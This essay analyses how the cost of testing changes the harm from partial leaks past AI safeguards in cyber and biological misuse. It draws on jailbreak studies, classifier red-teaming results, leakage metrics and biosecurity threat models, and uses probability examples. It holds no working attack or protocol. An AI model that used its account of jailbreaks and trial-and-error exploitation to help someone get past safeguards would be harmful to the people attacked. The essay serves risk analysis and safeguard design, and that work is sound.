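# How the cost of testing changes the harm from partial AI leaks in cyber, biological and chemical misuse

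## What a partial leak is and what it takes to test one

AI developers use safeguards to try to stop their models from helping people break into computer systems or make biological or chemical weapons. They train models to refuse, screen what goes into and comes out of them, and limit who may use them. These safeguards sometimes fail, often only in part. A partial leak is harmful help that gets past a model's safeguards but is incomplete, unreliable or limited to a few steps. Its value to the recipient depends heavily on how hard it is to check whether it works. Someone can find out that code is faulty by running it, but may need weeks, money and a fair amount of skill to find out that laboratory instructions are.

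### Safeguards and the ways they leak

Most developers first train the model to refuse malicious requests. Many then add a classifier, a separate AI system that checks the model's inputs and outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past these safeguards. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* (January 2026) describes tests in which the company's first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts on its Claude model from 86% to 4.4%.

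Many jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful questions in a field, so a person can use it to extract a whole chain of help. Anthropic therefore aims its strictest protections at universal jailbreaks and leaves narrower ones out of scope. Universal jailbreaks vary greatly in how hard they are to find. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI for the British government, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found them in every system it tested. An expert needed ten minutes to find one for one model, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) reports trying 1,500 jailbreaks on four flagship models. Two of the models had universal jailbreaks, which cost an average of roughly $58 and $278 each to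 find. The paper reports none for the other two but doesn't treat this as proof that they are secure. A person who can use a badly guarded model may therefore not need a partial leak, so partial leaks matter most where the safeguards are fairly good.

Some leaks are partial because only some of the answers get through. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, paid people to attack Anthropic's classifiers with a fixed set of eight dangerous questions. An answer counted as harmful if it earned at least half the marks of an unguarded model's answer, and a jailbreak counted as high-risk if it produced more than five harmful answers. Attackers found thirteen high-risk jailbreaks against an older set of classifiers, but only four produced all eight answers, and the other nine produced six or seven. Even all eight answers could be much less detailed than an unguarded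 model's, since half marks were enough.

Other leaks are partial because the answers are wrong. Models make mistakes even without a jailbreak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that leading models gave confident, incorrect answers at significant rates and that their code often had bugs. A jailbreak can make this worse, because the model has to work through whatever disguise the attacker has put on the question. When Cunningham and colleagues gave a jailbroken model hard but harmless science questions, its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one jailbreak and to 49% under another. That loss is shrinking, though. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that a small model lost about a third of its accuracy across 28 jailbreaks while the strongest model they tested lost under 8%, so a leaked answer can still be accurate.

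Good and bad answers look alike to the recipient of a partial leak. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a model's compliance with a harmful request does not show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it. Somebody has to find out whether each piece of the leak works, whether it is an answer, a step or a stretch of code.

### A bug and a dead cell culture

Two harmless examples show how different that job can be.

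Someone writes a short program to sort photographs by date. It runs for a second, then stops and prints an error message with a line number. That line contains a misspelled name. They correct it and run the program again. The whole process takes a few minutes.

This is fairly typical of programming. Alaboudi and LaToza (2021), in *An Exploratory Study of Debugging Episodes*, watched thirty hours of recorded work by eleven professional developers and timed 89 episodes of debugging, each from the first sign of a defect until the developer fixed it or gave up. Most lasted less than a few minutes, and in the short ones the developers mainly edited the code and tried it again. A few lasted more than a hundred minutes, and the longest quarter of the episodes took up most of the debugging time. Some bugs are hard to track down because the program runs to the end with no error message and produces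 the wrong result, or because the cause is far from where the symptom appears.

A student growing a common line of cells in a dish may find them dead after a week, with no error message to show why. According to the *UKCCCR Guidelines for the Use of Cell Lines in Cancer Research* (2000), British guidance for cancer laboratories, poor growth may come from the cells, the liquid they grow in, their surroundings, or some combination. To find the cause, the student has to compare old cells with fresh ones from the freezer, or one batch of liquid with another that differs in a single ingredient. These comparisons can take several rounds of growth, and the frozen cells need time to recover before they are much use for comparison.

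Contamination is another possible cause. *A Beginner's Guide to Cell Culture* (Weiskirchen, Schröder and colleagues, 2023) explains that quite different contaminants lead to the same slow growth, odd shapes and floating dead cells. One common group of bacteria is too small to see under an ordinary microscope and does not cloud the liquid. Specific tests, some of them quick, can detect it, but someone has to think to run one. A laboratory protocol from March 2026, *Protocol for generating a 3D hydrogel-based tumor resection model in vitro*, begins its advice on failing cultures by warning that there are many possible problems and perhaps as many causes.

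### Four parts of the cost of testing

The "cost" of a test can mean four things: its price, how long it takes, how dangerous it is, and how much the tester learns if it fails. Saying that the program is cheap to test and the cells are expensive doesn't distinguish among them.

The simplest difference is price. Running the photograph program again costs almost nothing, while growing another culture uses up materials, incubator space and somebody's working hours.

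Delay is the wait between trying something and seeing the result. The programmer can make fifty attempts in a day or so if each takes a few minutes, but fifty attempts that take a week each would fill most of a year. A well-equipped laboratory can save some of that time by growing many dishes side by side, but only if the student already has several ideas worth trying. When each attempt depends on the result of the last, they have to be done in sequence, and more money doesn't shorten the wait.

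Testing can also endanger the person doing it. Sorting photographs endangers nobody, but work with cells carries biological and chemical hazards that, as Weiskirchen and colleagues note, call for safety cabinets and protective equipment. The tester may also get caught. This risk reduces the advantage of code, because although a person can test a program unobserved on a private computer, a test against somebody else's system may alert its owner.

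The last part, and the easiest to overlook, is how much a tester learns from a failure. The programmer's failed run gave a line number, while the student had only dead cells after a failed week. Diagnosing which part of a failed attempt was at fault is a skill of its own. Doctoral students rarely get formal training in it and have to pick it up as they go, according to *Teaching troubleshooting skills to graduate students*, which describes a course at the University of Texas at Austin.

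How long an attempt takes and how much a failure reveals can vary independently. On a luggage lock with three dials of ten digits each, a wrong combination rules out only itself, but at three seconds a try anyone can run through all thousand in fifty minutes. If each try took a week, the same search could take nineteen years. If the lock also clicked whenever a single dial was in the right place, thirty tries would always be enough, and the search would take at most about seven months. Searching is therefore manageable when either attempts are quick or failures are informative, but the dead cell culture is both slow and uninformative.

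Help with one part may therefore leave the others unchanged. A model that suggests likely reasons for a failed culture improves the diagnosis but doesn't make the cells grow faster.

### Uplift and tacit knowledge

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the tools they already have. A fragment that anyone could find as quickly in a textbook gives no uplift, even if it looks alarming. Studies of uplift therefore compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet, for example. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), AI safety researchers mostly use the word when the added capability might create or increase a risk, while researchers on human performance use it for any measurable gain.

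Knowing more is also different from being able to do more. Most studies of biological uplift have asked people to write plans or protocols, but *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reserves the term "real uplift" for what people can then carry out at the bench. The gap between knowing and doing is much narrower for code, because a leaked program can already be run, whereas someone still has to do the laboratory work that a leaked protocol describes.

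Most of what the description leaves out is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. In *Tacit Knowing*, the philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) writes that "there are things that we know but cannot tell," and gives the example of riding a bicycle, which people can do without being able to say how they keep their balance. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) counts as tacit everything about laboratory work that written protocols usually omit, from the quirks of a particular set-up to muscle memory.

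*Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) describes a case from the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American research centre whose scientists were moving whole genomes into bacterial cells. Two of them did the same procedure in parallel, at the same bench and with the same reagents. One got 2,000 successful colonies and the other got 20. The second scientist had tried to copy the first one's movements exactly and could not say what the difference was. The transplants had failed for two years before that team made them work, and the published article described those difficulties in only two sentences.

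Tacit knowledge matters for testing a protocol as well as for carrying it out. An expert whose attempt fails can reasonably suspect the protocol, but a beginner will struggle to tell whether the protocol was wrong or they made a mistake. A beginner may therefore discard a correct fragment after executing it badly, or spend months practising a procedure that could never have worked. Code avoids most of this problem because a computer executes the same program in the same way regardless of the user's skill.

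Researchers disagree about how much of a barrier tacit knowledge still is, now that people can ask a model for advice in the middle of an experiment. Sandbrink thought in 2023 that tailored instructions and troubleshooting help might remove some of the barrier. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, still calls tacit knowledge a significant barrier for non-experts, but also reports mixed results from laboratory tasks, including a trial of novices, and cites an analysis that describes the barrier as overstated.

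### The question, and two meanings of "more harm"

Suppose two models leak to the same degree. Each answers six of eight dangerous questions, and two of the six answers are wrong. One model's questions are about attack code and the other's are about laboratory work. Does the same degree of leakage do more harm where errors are easier to find?

Quick testing can make a partial leak more harmful, because someone working with code can try each fragment, discard the bad ones and go back for replacements. In a laboratory, two wrong answers among four right ones may go unnoticed for a long time. But slow testing also makes each correct answer more valuable, since avoiding a failed attempt matters much more when an attempt takes a month than when it takes a minute.

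"More harm" is also ambiguous. It can mean that an attack is more likely to succeed, or that a successful attack does more damage. Sandbrink similarly distinguishes AI that gives more people access to existing capabilities from AI that raises the maximum damage anyone could do. Easy testing mainly affects the likelihood of success and doesn't determine how much damage a success would do. A leak that raises the likelihood more can therefore add less expected harm. As an invented example, suppose one leak raises the chance of a successful attack from 10% to 50%, and success would do one unit of damage. That leak adds 0.4 units of expected harm. If another leak raises the chance only from zero to 1%, but success would do a hundred units of damage, it adds one unit of expected harm.

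## A simple model of trial and error with unreliable answers

The calculations below use elementary probability to show how much easy testing can raise a person's chance of success. The person asks an AI model for a fragment, tests it, and asks for another if it fails. The prices and probabilities are invented, except where they come from a named study.

### The cost of one working fragment

Assume that every fragment has the same probability p of being right, whatever happened with the earlier ones, and that the test never gives a wrong verdict. The person pays g to obtain a fragment and t to test it. If one fragment in five is right, they will need five tries on average, and in general they will need 1/p tries. The expected cost of a working fragment is therefore

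(g + t) / p.

With p = 0.2 and g = $1, the expected cost is $10 if a test costs $1 and $25,005 if a test costs $5,000. The leak's accuracy and the cost of extracting it are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the cost of testing.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same formula to compare the value for money of AI models. It divides the expected cost of one attempt by its probability of success, again assuming independent attempts, so the result is infinite for a problem that a model never solves. The formula has no separate term for testing, but this hardly matters because the paper scores models on benchmark questions with known answers. Someone with a leaked fragment has no known answers to check against, and in laboratory work t can be so much larger than g that the price of using the AI model makes little difference.

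The formula also gives the lowest accuracy at which a search is worth its cost. Suppose a working fragment is worth $50,000 to the person. With the $1 test, the search is profitable if more than one fragment in 25,000 is right. With the $5,000 test, about one in ten has to be right. A leak that is far too unreliable to be worth pursuing in a field with expensive tests can therefore be well worth pursuing in a field with cheap ones.

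Time adds up across tests as money does, but danger doesn't, because a single injury or arrest may end the search. If each test carries a 2% risk of that, someone who needs five tests has a 90% chance of getting through them safely, while someone who needs fifty has a 36% chance.

### Chains of steps

Most tasks need several fragments, one for each step, and all of them have to be right. If the person can test each step alone, they can get the first one working, keep it, and move on to the second. The expected number of tests is then the sum of 1/p over the steps, where p is the chance that an attempt at a step is right. If they can test only the finished whole, and replace every step after a failure, all the steps have to be right in the same run, and the expected number of runs is the product of 1/p over the steps. For ten steps that are each right half the time, the expected number is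 20 tests in the first case and 1,024 full runs in the second.

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave both rules in *Design for a Brain* (1952), where he asked how long a system with many parts takes to settle into a stable state. He also considered parts that settle independently and at the same time, which is faster still. Testing all ten steps side by side still uses 20 tests on average but takes only about five rounds. That helps a person whose tests are slow, provided they can run ten at once.

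Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, described what is in effect a much larger version of the luggage lock. His safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will go through about half of them before the door opens, which is fifty billion billion trials. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time and needs about 500 trials. (Both figures are half of what the product and sum rules give, because Simon's burglar never tries the same setting twice.)

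Simon warned in a footnote that the safe may exaggerate the saving because it treats every arrangement as equally probable. The same caution applies to leaks because an AI model's answers are usually much better than random guesses. If each of the ten steps is right 90% of the time, the person needs only about three whole runs on average, compared with 11 tests if they check each step separately. The product rule therefore greatly increases the number of whole runs needed only when the fragments are inaccurate.

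It also describes the worst case, in which a failed run reveals nothing about where the fault lies. With ten steps at 50%, one reliable check halfway through splits the chain into two chains of five, and the expected number of runs falls from 1,024 to 64, each half as long. If every failed run instead stops at the first faulty step and identifies it, as an error message with a line number does, the person can replace that step and keep the rest. They will meet ten wrong fragments on average, so they can expect ten failed runs and one successful one, a total of 11, even if each run costs as much as before.

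Neither field follows a single rule. Laboratory workers can often check an intermediate product, and some faulty programs run to the end without reporting an error. The number of steps a person can check separately, and the time and money each check takes, matter more than the field.

### What a tester learns from a failure

Some failures are also stronger evidence against a fragment than others. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the probability that the fragment is right after a failed test. This equals the probability that it was right before the test, multiplied by the probability that a right fragment would fail, and divided by the overall probability of a failure.

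Suppose the person initially thinks a code fragment has a 20% chance of being right. Suppose also that right fragments run 95% of the time and wrong ones never do. After one failure, the chance that the fragment is right falls to (0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8), or about 1.2%, so the person can discard it with little risk of losing correct code.

Now suppose that the fragment is a set of laboratory instructions, and that an unskilled person following correct instructions succeeds only 10% of the time. One failure then lowers the person's belief that the instructions are correct from 20% to (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8), or 18.4%. The person has spent money and weeks of work and learned almost nothing about whether the instructions are correct. They would need 29 failures in a row to become as sceptical as the programmer was after one.

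Skill changes this result a good deal. If an experienced worker can make correct instructions succeed 80% of the time, one failure lowers their belief that the instructions are correct from 20% to 4.8%. Correct instructions usually work for an expert at the first attempt, and incorrect ones are easier to recognise.

A lack of skill also raises the expected cost, because a try succeeds only if the instructions are right and the person carries them out properly. In the laboratory example, that happens in 2% of tries, which raises the expected cost from $25,005 to $250,050. The equivalent correction for the code raises its expected cost from $10 to about $10.53. The laboratory example uses an invented 10% chance that a novice carries out correct instructions properly, which trials with novices can replace with measured success rates.

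### Where accuracy adds most

A change in the accuracy of the leaked fragments can affect the danger more when testing is expensive, even though any leak has so far looked more dangerous when testing is cheap.

Most people can't keep testing until something works. A little over $15,000 pays for three tries at the higher price used above, or about 7,500 tries at the lower one. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* to study repeated attempts by AI models. Suppose a better AI model or a better jailbreak raises p from 0.02 to 0.2.

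| Chance that a fragment is right | Success within 3 tests | Success within 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no useful leak) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 6% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 49% | nearly 100% |

With 100 tests, the flawed leak already gives the person a high chance of success, and making it ten times as accurate adds only 13 percentage points. With three tests, the flawed leak is nearly useless, and the same improvement adds 43 points. A flawed leak is therefore still useful to someone who can run many tests, but greater accuracy helps more when they can run only a few.

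This has a limit, since a person with only one test gains 18 percentage points from the improvement in accuracy, less than a person with three. The gain is largest at about twelve tests, where the chance of success rises from 22% to 93%.

Accuracy matters even more when a task is a chain of steps. Suppose a person can test ten steps only as a whole and can afford three runs. The chance that at least one run succeeds is 0.3% if each step is right half the time, and 72% if each is right 90% of the time.

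A jailbreak can make a model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, measured a fall from 74% to 32%. Suppose a task has five steps and the model gets each one right at those rates. After the fall, a person who can test each step alone would need about 16 tests instead of 7, while a person who can test only the whole would need about 298 runs instead of 4 or 5. The added errors would inconvenience the first person but come close to stopping the second. Developers shouldn't count on such errors, though, because the strongest model that Zhu and colleagues tested lost little accuracy.

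The table also shows how safety tests that give an AI model one attempt per question can mislead. Such a test would show success rates of 2% and 20% here, which are a poor guide to what a persistent user could achieve. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) argues more generally that companies and regulators need to predict risk over many attempts, often from far fewer samples.

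### Errors that repeat

These calculations all assume that each fragment is right or wrong independently of the others, but AI models tend to repeat their mistakes. In the extreme case, a model that is right 20% of the time might always be right on one question in five and always wrong on the rest. Asking again then doesn't help, so the chance of success is 20% whether someone runs three tests or a hundred. If the answers were independent, it would be 49% with three tests and nearly 100% with a hundred. Repeated errors therefore reduce the chance of success most for people who can run many tests.

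Real AI models fall somewhere between that extreme and full independence. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong answers to the same question match. The experiment asked each question eight times of two sizes of Qwen3, an openly available AI model whose step-by-step reasoning can be turned on or off. With reasoning on, two wrong answers matched between 19% and 77% of the time, depending on the set of questions, and they matched more often than with reasoning off in all ten comparisons. The highest figures came from multiple-choice questions, where there are few ways to be wrong. On open-ended mathematics, which is more like writing a program or a protocol, the range was 19% to 59%. Reasoning also made the AI model wrong less often, so there were fewer questions on which it could repeat a wrong answer.

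Switching to a different AI model helps less than it would if models made independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance, and more accurate models agreed more often. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three well-known models on 568 questions, so asking all three was only marginally more informative than asking one.

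Even so, a person who can test answers can find correct ones that a majority vote among models would miss. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. On questions that some of them got wrong, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, which was worse than the best single model. Yet at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, so a person who could check each answer would get many more right than one who could only count votes. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) explains that repeating a question makes it likely that at least one answer will be right, but picking one of the answers at random is no better than asking once.

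In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) collected 16 responses to each of 150 competition mathematics questions from three open models. When the majority was wrong, the right answer was often missing from all 16. More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the verdict, whereas writing and running a program corrected more errors than it introduced. A test may therefore both sort good answers from bad and supply a correction that the AI model would not have reached by thinking again.

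A related problem is that p varies from one question to another, even when the tries are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues found that on any single problem, the results matched the formula and the chance of success rose quickly with more attempts. The average over many problems rose much more slowly, because a few were very hard. In a chain, one such step can account for most of the testing. If nine steps have a 50% chance of success and a tenth has a 0.1% chance, a person testing the steps one by one needs 1,018 tests on average, instead of the 20 needed if all ten were at 50%. Those 1,018 tests take about 17 hours at a minute each, and almost twenty years at a week each.

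### Faulty tests, fixed budgets and learning

The Bayes example assumed that wrong fragments never pass, but in practice they sometimes do, even with code. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which studied repeated attempts at programming and mathematics problems, notes that software tests can pass wrong code and reject right code. Passing wrong fragments matters more when right ones are rare. Suppose a test passes 95% of right fragments and 5% of wrong ones. If 20% of fragments are right, 83% of those that pass are right. If only 2% are right, 28% of those that pass are right. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same pattern for AI models that solve mathematics problems, where a pass is more likely to be false if it took more attempts.

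Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the effect on code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They took programs that had passed the ordinary tests for two sets of simple programming problems and ran much more thorough tests on them. The weaker the AI model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. Trying again can't remove these false passes, so accuracy reaches a ceiling no matter how many attempts the person makes. When the researchers counted a false pass as a loss, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

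This only partly weakens the case that cheap tests make almost any leak usable, because Stroebl and colleagues studied someone who has only the weak test. Adding a second test with the same error rates, but whose errors are independent of the first test's, would raise the 28% to 88%. With code, the second test may take another minute. In a laboratory, it may take another month, and a false pass at an early step can waste all the later work that depends on it.

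How people divide their budget of attempts also matters. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) compared two ways of dividing attempts among 1,319 school mathematics problems, with a budget of one attempt per problem on average. An AI model that kept trying each problem until it succeeded solved 34% of them. When it moved on after each failure and came back later, it solved 81%. Someone who needs any one of several alternatives can likewise leave a hard one behind, but someone who needs every step in a chain can't, so a single hard step can use up the whole budget.

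Finally, the formulas leave out learning. Simon wrote that people search selectively because they use feedback from what they have tried and experience with similar problems. If exactly one of five fragments is right, a person who crosses off each failure needs three tries on average, compared with five for someone who picks at random each time. If they also learn enough from each failure to halve the chance that the next try fails, they need about two.

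People in laboratories also learn, including the manual skill they lacked at the start. Suppose practice raises the chance that correct instructions work from 10% to 50%. A failure then tells them more, lowering their belief that the instructions are correct from 20% to 11%, a larger drop than before practice. But each lesson still requires a full test. Only experiments that measure code repair and success at the bench can show how quickly people and AI models improve after a failure.

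### A measure of leakage that leaves out testing

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed a way to put a number on partial leaks. They object to the usual practice of judging each answer as either harmful or acceptable, because an adversary can learn something dangerous from several answers that each look acceptable. Their measure, impermissible information leakage, compares how strongly the adversary believes in the right answer to a forbidden question before and after seeing the AI model's outputs:

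leakage = belief after × log (belief after / belief before).

The logarithm measures the proportional rise in belief. On its own, it would be the same for a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% as for a rise from 10% to 90%, since both are ninefold. Multiplying by the final belief gives the second rise a hundred times the weight of the first. If a question has several harmful answers, Glukhov and colleagues add up the terms for all of them. To assess a whole system, they average over the outputs the AI model might give.

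The measure counts what an adversary learns from the model's outputs, but not what they learn by testing afterwards. The experiments involved no testing either. The adversary was another AI model answering multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry, and the researchers measured its belief by the probability it gave to the right option.

An example shows how much the formula can leave out. Suppose a question has a million possible answers, all equally likely at first, and a leak narrows them to five. The belief in the right one rises from one in a million to 20%, but the formula scores this leak only 18% as high as one that names the right answer outright. For someone who can test an answer in a minute, the two leaks are worth nearly the same, because testing five answers takes five minutes and testing a million takes almost two years. For someone whose tests take a month each, having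 one candidate instead of five can save months of work. The score is the same in both cases, so it understates the value of a partial leak where testing is quick and comes closer to it where testing is slow.

Glukhov and colleagues prove that an adversary can't raise the expected leakage by processing the outputs further, such as by combining or summarising them. The proof doesn't cover tests, because a test result comes from a computer system or a culture dish and adds information that the outputs didn't contain. One could include test results in the record of what the adversary has seen, but the score would then depend on the adversary's equipment, skill and patience as well as on the AI model.

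The omission matters most for the safeguard that Glukhov and colleagues propose, a cap on expected leakage. The same cap would leave a person with cheap tests much closer to a working answer than a person with expensive ones. Tightening the cap for everyone has a drawback, since they also show that such caps limit how useful the AI model can be to people with legitimate questions.

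## Expert arguments about what can be tested before an attack

Cheap tests may cover only part of an attack. An exploit that works on a private computer may still fail against a defended network, and an organism that grows in a dish may not survive outside it. Specialists in computer security and in biosecurity have each distinguished what an attacker can check beforehand from what the attacker can learn only by carrying out the attack.

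### Offline code and live networks

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026), the security researcher Sean Heelan asked which parts of hacking AI could take over. He had just used AI agents to write working exploits for a previously unknown vulnerability. He calls a task industrialised when the AI processing an organisation can buy, rather than the number of skilled people it has, limits how much of the task it gets done.

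Heelan says this requires an AI agent that can search for solutions with suitable tools and check them quickly and accurately, both without human help. Writing exploits meets both conditions. An exploit should let someone do something the software forbids, so the agent can run it on the attacker's own machine and see whether it works.

Tasks also differ in whether the agent can finish the search offline and use the solution afterwards. It can't do this for much of an intrusion, because getting into a network, moving through it, staying there and taking data out all involve some searching in the real network, where defenders are watching. A wrong move can get the attacker thrown out and may expose the whole operation. Heelan therefore thinks his experiments are weaker evidence about these tasks.

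The value of an unreliable leak depends on how safely the attacker can test it. As an invented example, suppose an attack takes 20 steps and the leaked advice is right 90% of the time at each. Offline, an attacker who can test every step separately needs about 22 tries on average, so the errors add only about two. In a live network where any error ends the operation, the chance of getting through all 20 steps is 12%. Defenders don't notice every error, though. If they notice one in five and the attacker can retry after the others, the chance rises to 64%.

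The need for live testing is a weaker barrier to indiscriminate attacks than to targeted ones. Someone who wants to get into one particular organisation may have only one good chance, whereas a criminal who will accept any victim can fail at most of them. If the criminal has a 12% chance at each of 50 organisations, and the organisations don't warn each other, the criminal is almost certain to get into at least one.

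Heelan also doesn't expect the live tasks to stay out of AI's reach. He compares them to the work of the engineers who keep large online services running, where an agent that deletes a company's main database can't go back and try something else. He argues that if companies start selling agents that do this work successfully with general-purpose models, the same models can probably do a good deal of live hacking. In January 2026, he knew of no company that had fully automated the work, but much stronger models have come out since.

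A realistic test of an attack on industrial equipment needs the machinery or something very like it. An attacker can check on a private computer that the code runs as intended, but the damage depends on how the machinery responds. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Broad, Markoff and Sanger reported in the New York Times in January 2011, relying on unnamed experts, that Israel had tested the worm on centrifuges virtually identical to Iran's. Few organisations could set up such a test, and its cost would be closer to that of a large laboratory project than to that of ordinary software testing.

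### Survival in a laboratory and behaviour in the world

A similar argument about biology leads to a much stronger conclusion. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Michael Montague (2023), then at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States, set out to show who could develop a biological agent capable of causing a global catastrophe. He uses a theoretical model because there is so little data. He argues that such an agent would have to spread by itself over large areas and be new to the people defending against it. Its developers would also have to design it, build it, test it, learn from the result and start again, as the developers of every technology do.

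Montague argues that the difficulty lies in testing. What he calls viability testing can show that an organism survives and functions under controlled laboratory conditions. But laboratories exclude competitors, predators, immune responses and everything else that makes experiments hard to repeat, and these factors largely determine what an organism does in the world. Testing whether it would spread outside the laboratory requires a different kind of test, which he describes as complex, slow, hard and expensive.

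Montague doesn't think calculation can replace that test. A virus has few genes and reproduces by using a host with tens of thousands, and the behaviour of other hosts also affects what happens. His example from nature is the virus behind COVID-19, which spread so widely partly because people could pass it on without symptoms. No single viral gene accounts for that spread, which also depended on human biology and on habits such as wearing masks. He attributes 99% or more of how any agent spreads to its environment. Greater intelligence doesn't solve the problem because the necessary data is missing. He compares it to the equation Y = X + 7, which no amount of mathematical skill can solve without another piece of information.

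A small change to the design may alter how the organism spreads, so the developer has to test every new version, one after another, which multiplies the work. A novel agent is more dangerous because defenders know nothing about it, but its developer also knows nothing about how it will spread.

Releasing untested versions and watching what happened might save money, but Montague argues that the authorities could also see any effects that were easy to see, and that effects that were hard to see would be expensive to observe. He concludes that only a deliberate and well-resourced programme could develop a novel agent of this kind. He thinks individuals and very small groups lack the means, and states mostly have easier ways to fight wars. He therefore considers the most relevant remaining threat to be ideological organisations large enough to pay for the work and small enough to escape notice.

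This conclusion depends on how hard it is to test an agent in the world. Montague estimates that this is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps, but he doesn't derive those figures from measurements. His argument also shows more convincingly that an attacker couldn't know whether an untested agent would spread than that it wouldn't spread. He answers that most genetically altered organisms do badly in the wild and that an untested novel one would probably fail completely. But he also says people have very little experience designing whole organisms, so the probability of failure is uncertain.

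Montague accepts several limits to his argument. Someone who uses a known agent avoids the expensive test because its behaviour is already known, although defenders also know more about it. He makes an exception for one eradicated disease, which is familiar to medicine but which an attacker could plausibly obtain only through biotechnology. His argument about unpredictable environments is also weaker for farms, because farmers keep conditions uniform much as laboratories do. An attacker can also rely on a delivery system instead of self-spread, but Montague regards the result as equivalent to a chemical weapon because it reaches only as far as the delivery system takes it.

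If Montague is right, an AI model that leaks help with designing or building a novel agent doesn't help with the most expensive part of the work. He also argues that restricting access to biological tools brings little security, and that governments should look for large testing programmes instead. This conclusion doesn't follow for known agents, because laboratory skill may still be the main obstacle and a leak about laboratory work could matter a great deal.

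### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

Montague wrote partly in answer to Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020). He reads it as arguing that small actors, such as biohackers and disgruntled students, together make up most of the danger, but this doesn't match the paper's own summary. Sandberg and Nelson model a biological attack as a chain of steps, and more powerful actors are more likely to complete each step. In this model, if an attack happens, the perpetrator is likely to be a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. Weak actors quickly become the more likely source only when the number of steps falls.

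In a simplified example, 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of completing any step, ten strong actors each have a 90% chance, and everyone tries once. If an attack takes six steps, the strong actors can expect about five successes between them and the weak actors 0.01. If it takes only two steps, the strong actors can expect about eight successes and the weak actors 100. Help that removes steps can therefore change which actors pose the most danger, as well as increase the total danger.

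Sandberg and Nelson also found that when the steps are unequal, the hardest one limits actors most. Montague's real-world test would be such a step. If the two-step chain gains a third step that weak actors complete once in 10,000 tries and strong actors complete half the time, expected successes fall back to 0.01 for weak actors and to about four for strong ones. The two papers therefore agree more than Montague suggests. They differ mainly over whether one step is that much harder than the rest, and his exceptions imply that for some attacks it isn't.

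Others do hold the view that Montague attributes to them. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, places most of the risk with relatively poorly resourced actors. It argues that bioterrorism is rare mostly because of technological limits, and that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available, as AI might make it.

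*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk of an epidemic started by individuals or very small groups who make a virus for that purpose. Righetti's model multiplies the number of people able to make one by the chances that they would try, avoid being stopped and start an epidemic. He estimates the annual probability of such an epidemic at 0.15%. If future AI coached people through laboratory and operational work and enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make viruses of a certain complexity, he estimates that the probability would rise to 1.0% without further safeguards. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

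Righetti estimates a chance of about 20%, with a range of 10% to 40%, that an attack, once carried out, grows into an epidemic. This is the figure most relevant to Montague's argument, and Righetti leaves it unchanged when he adds the AI coach. The extra risk in this scenario comes mostly from the larger number of people who could make a virus. If an untested agent had only a 2% chance of spreading, the total would fall about tenfold, from 1.0% to 0.1% a year. However, Montague and Righetti aren't always considering the same kind of agent. Montague's argument is about novel agents, while Righetti treats AI help in discovering new viruses as a separate scenario with greater expected harm.

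Experts also disagree about the laboratory stage. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, reports rough estimates of how many Americans have the skill and access to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND, an American research institute, estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and more with the private sector included, while Montague estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how hard one laboratory step is and whether colleagues would notice a long unauthorised project. The estimates cover how many people could make a virus, not how many could find out how a novel one would behave.

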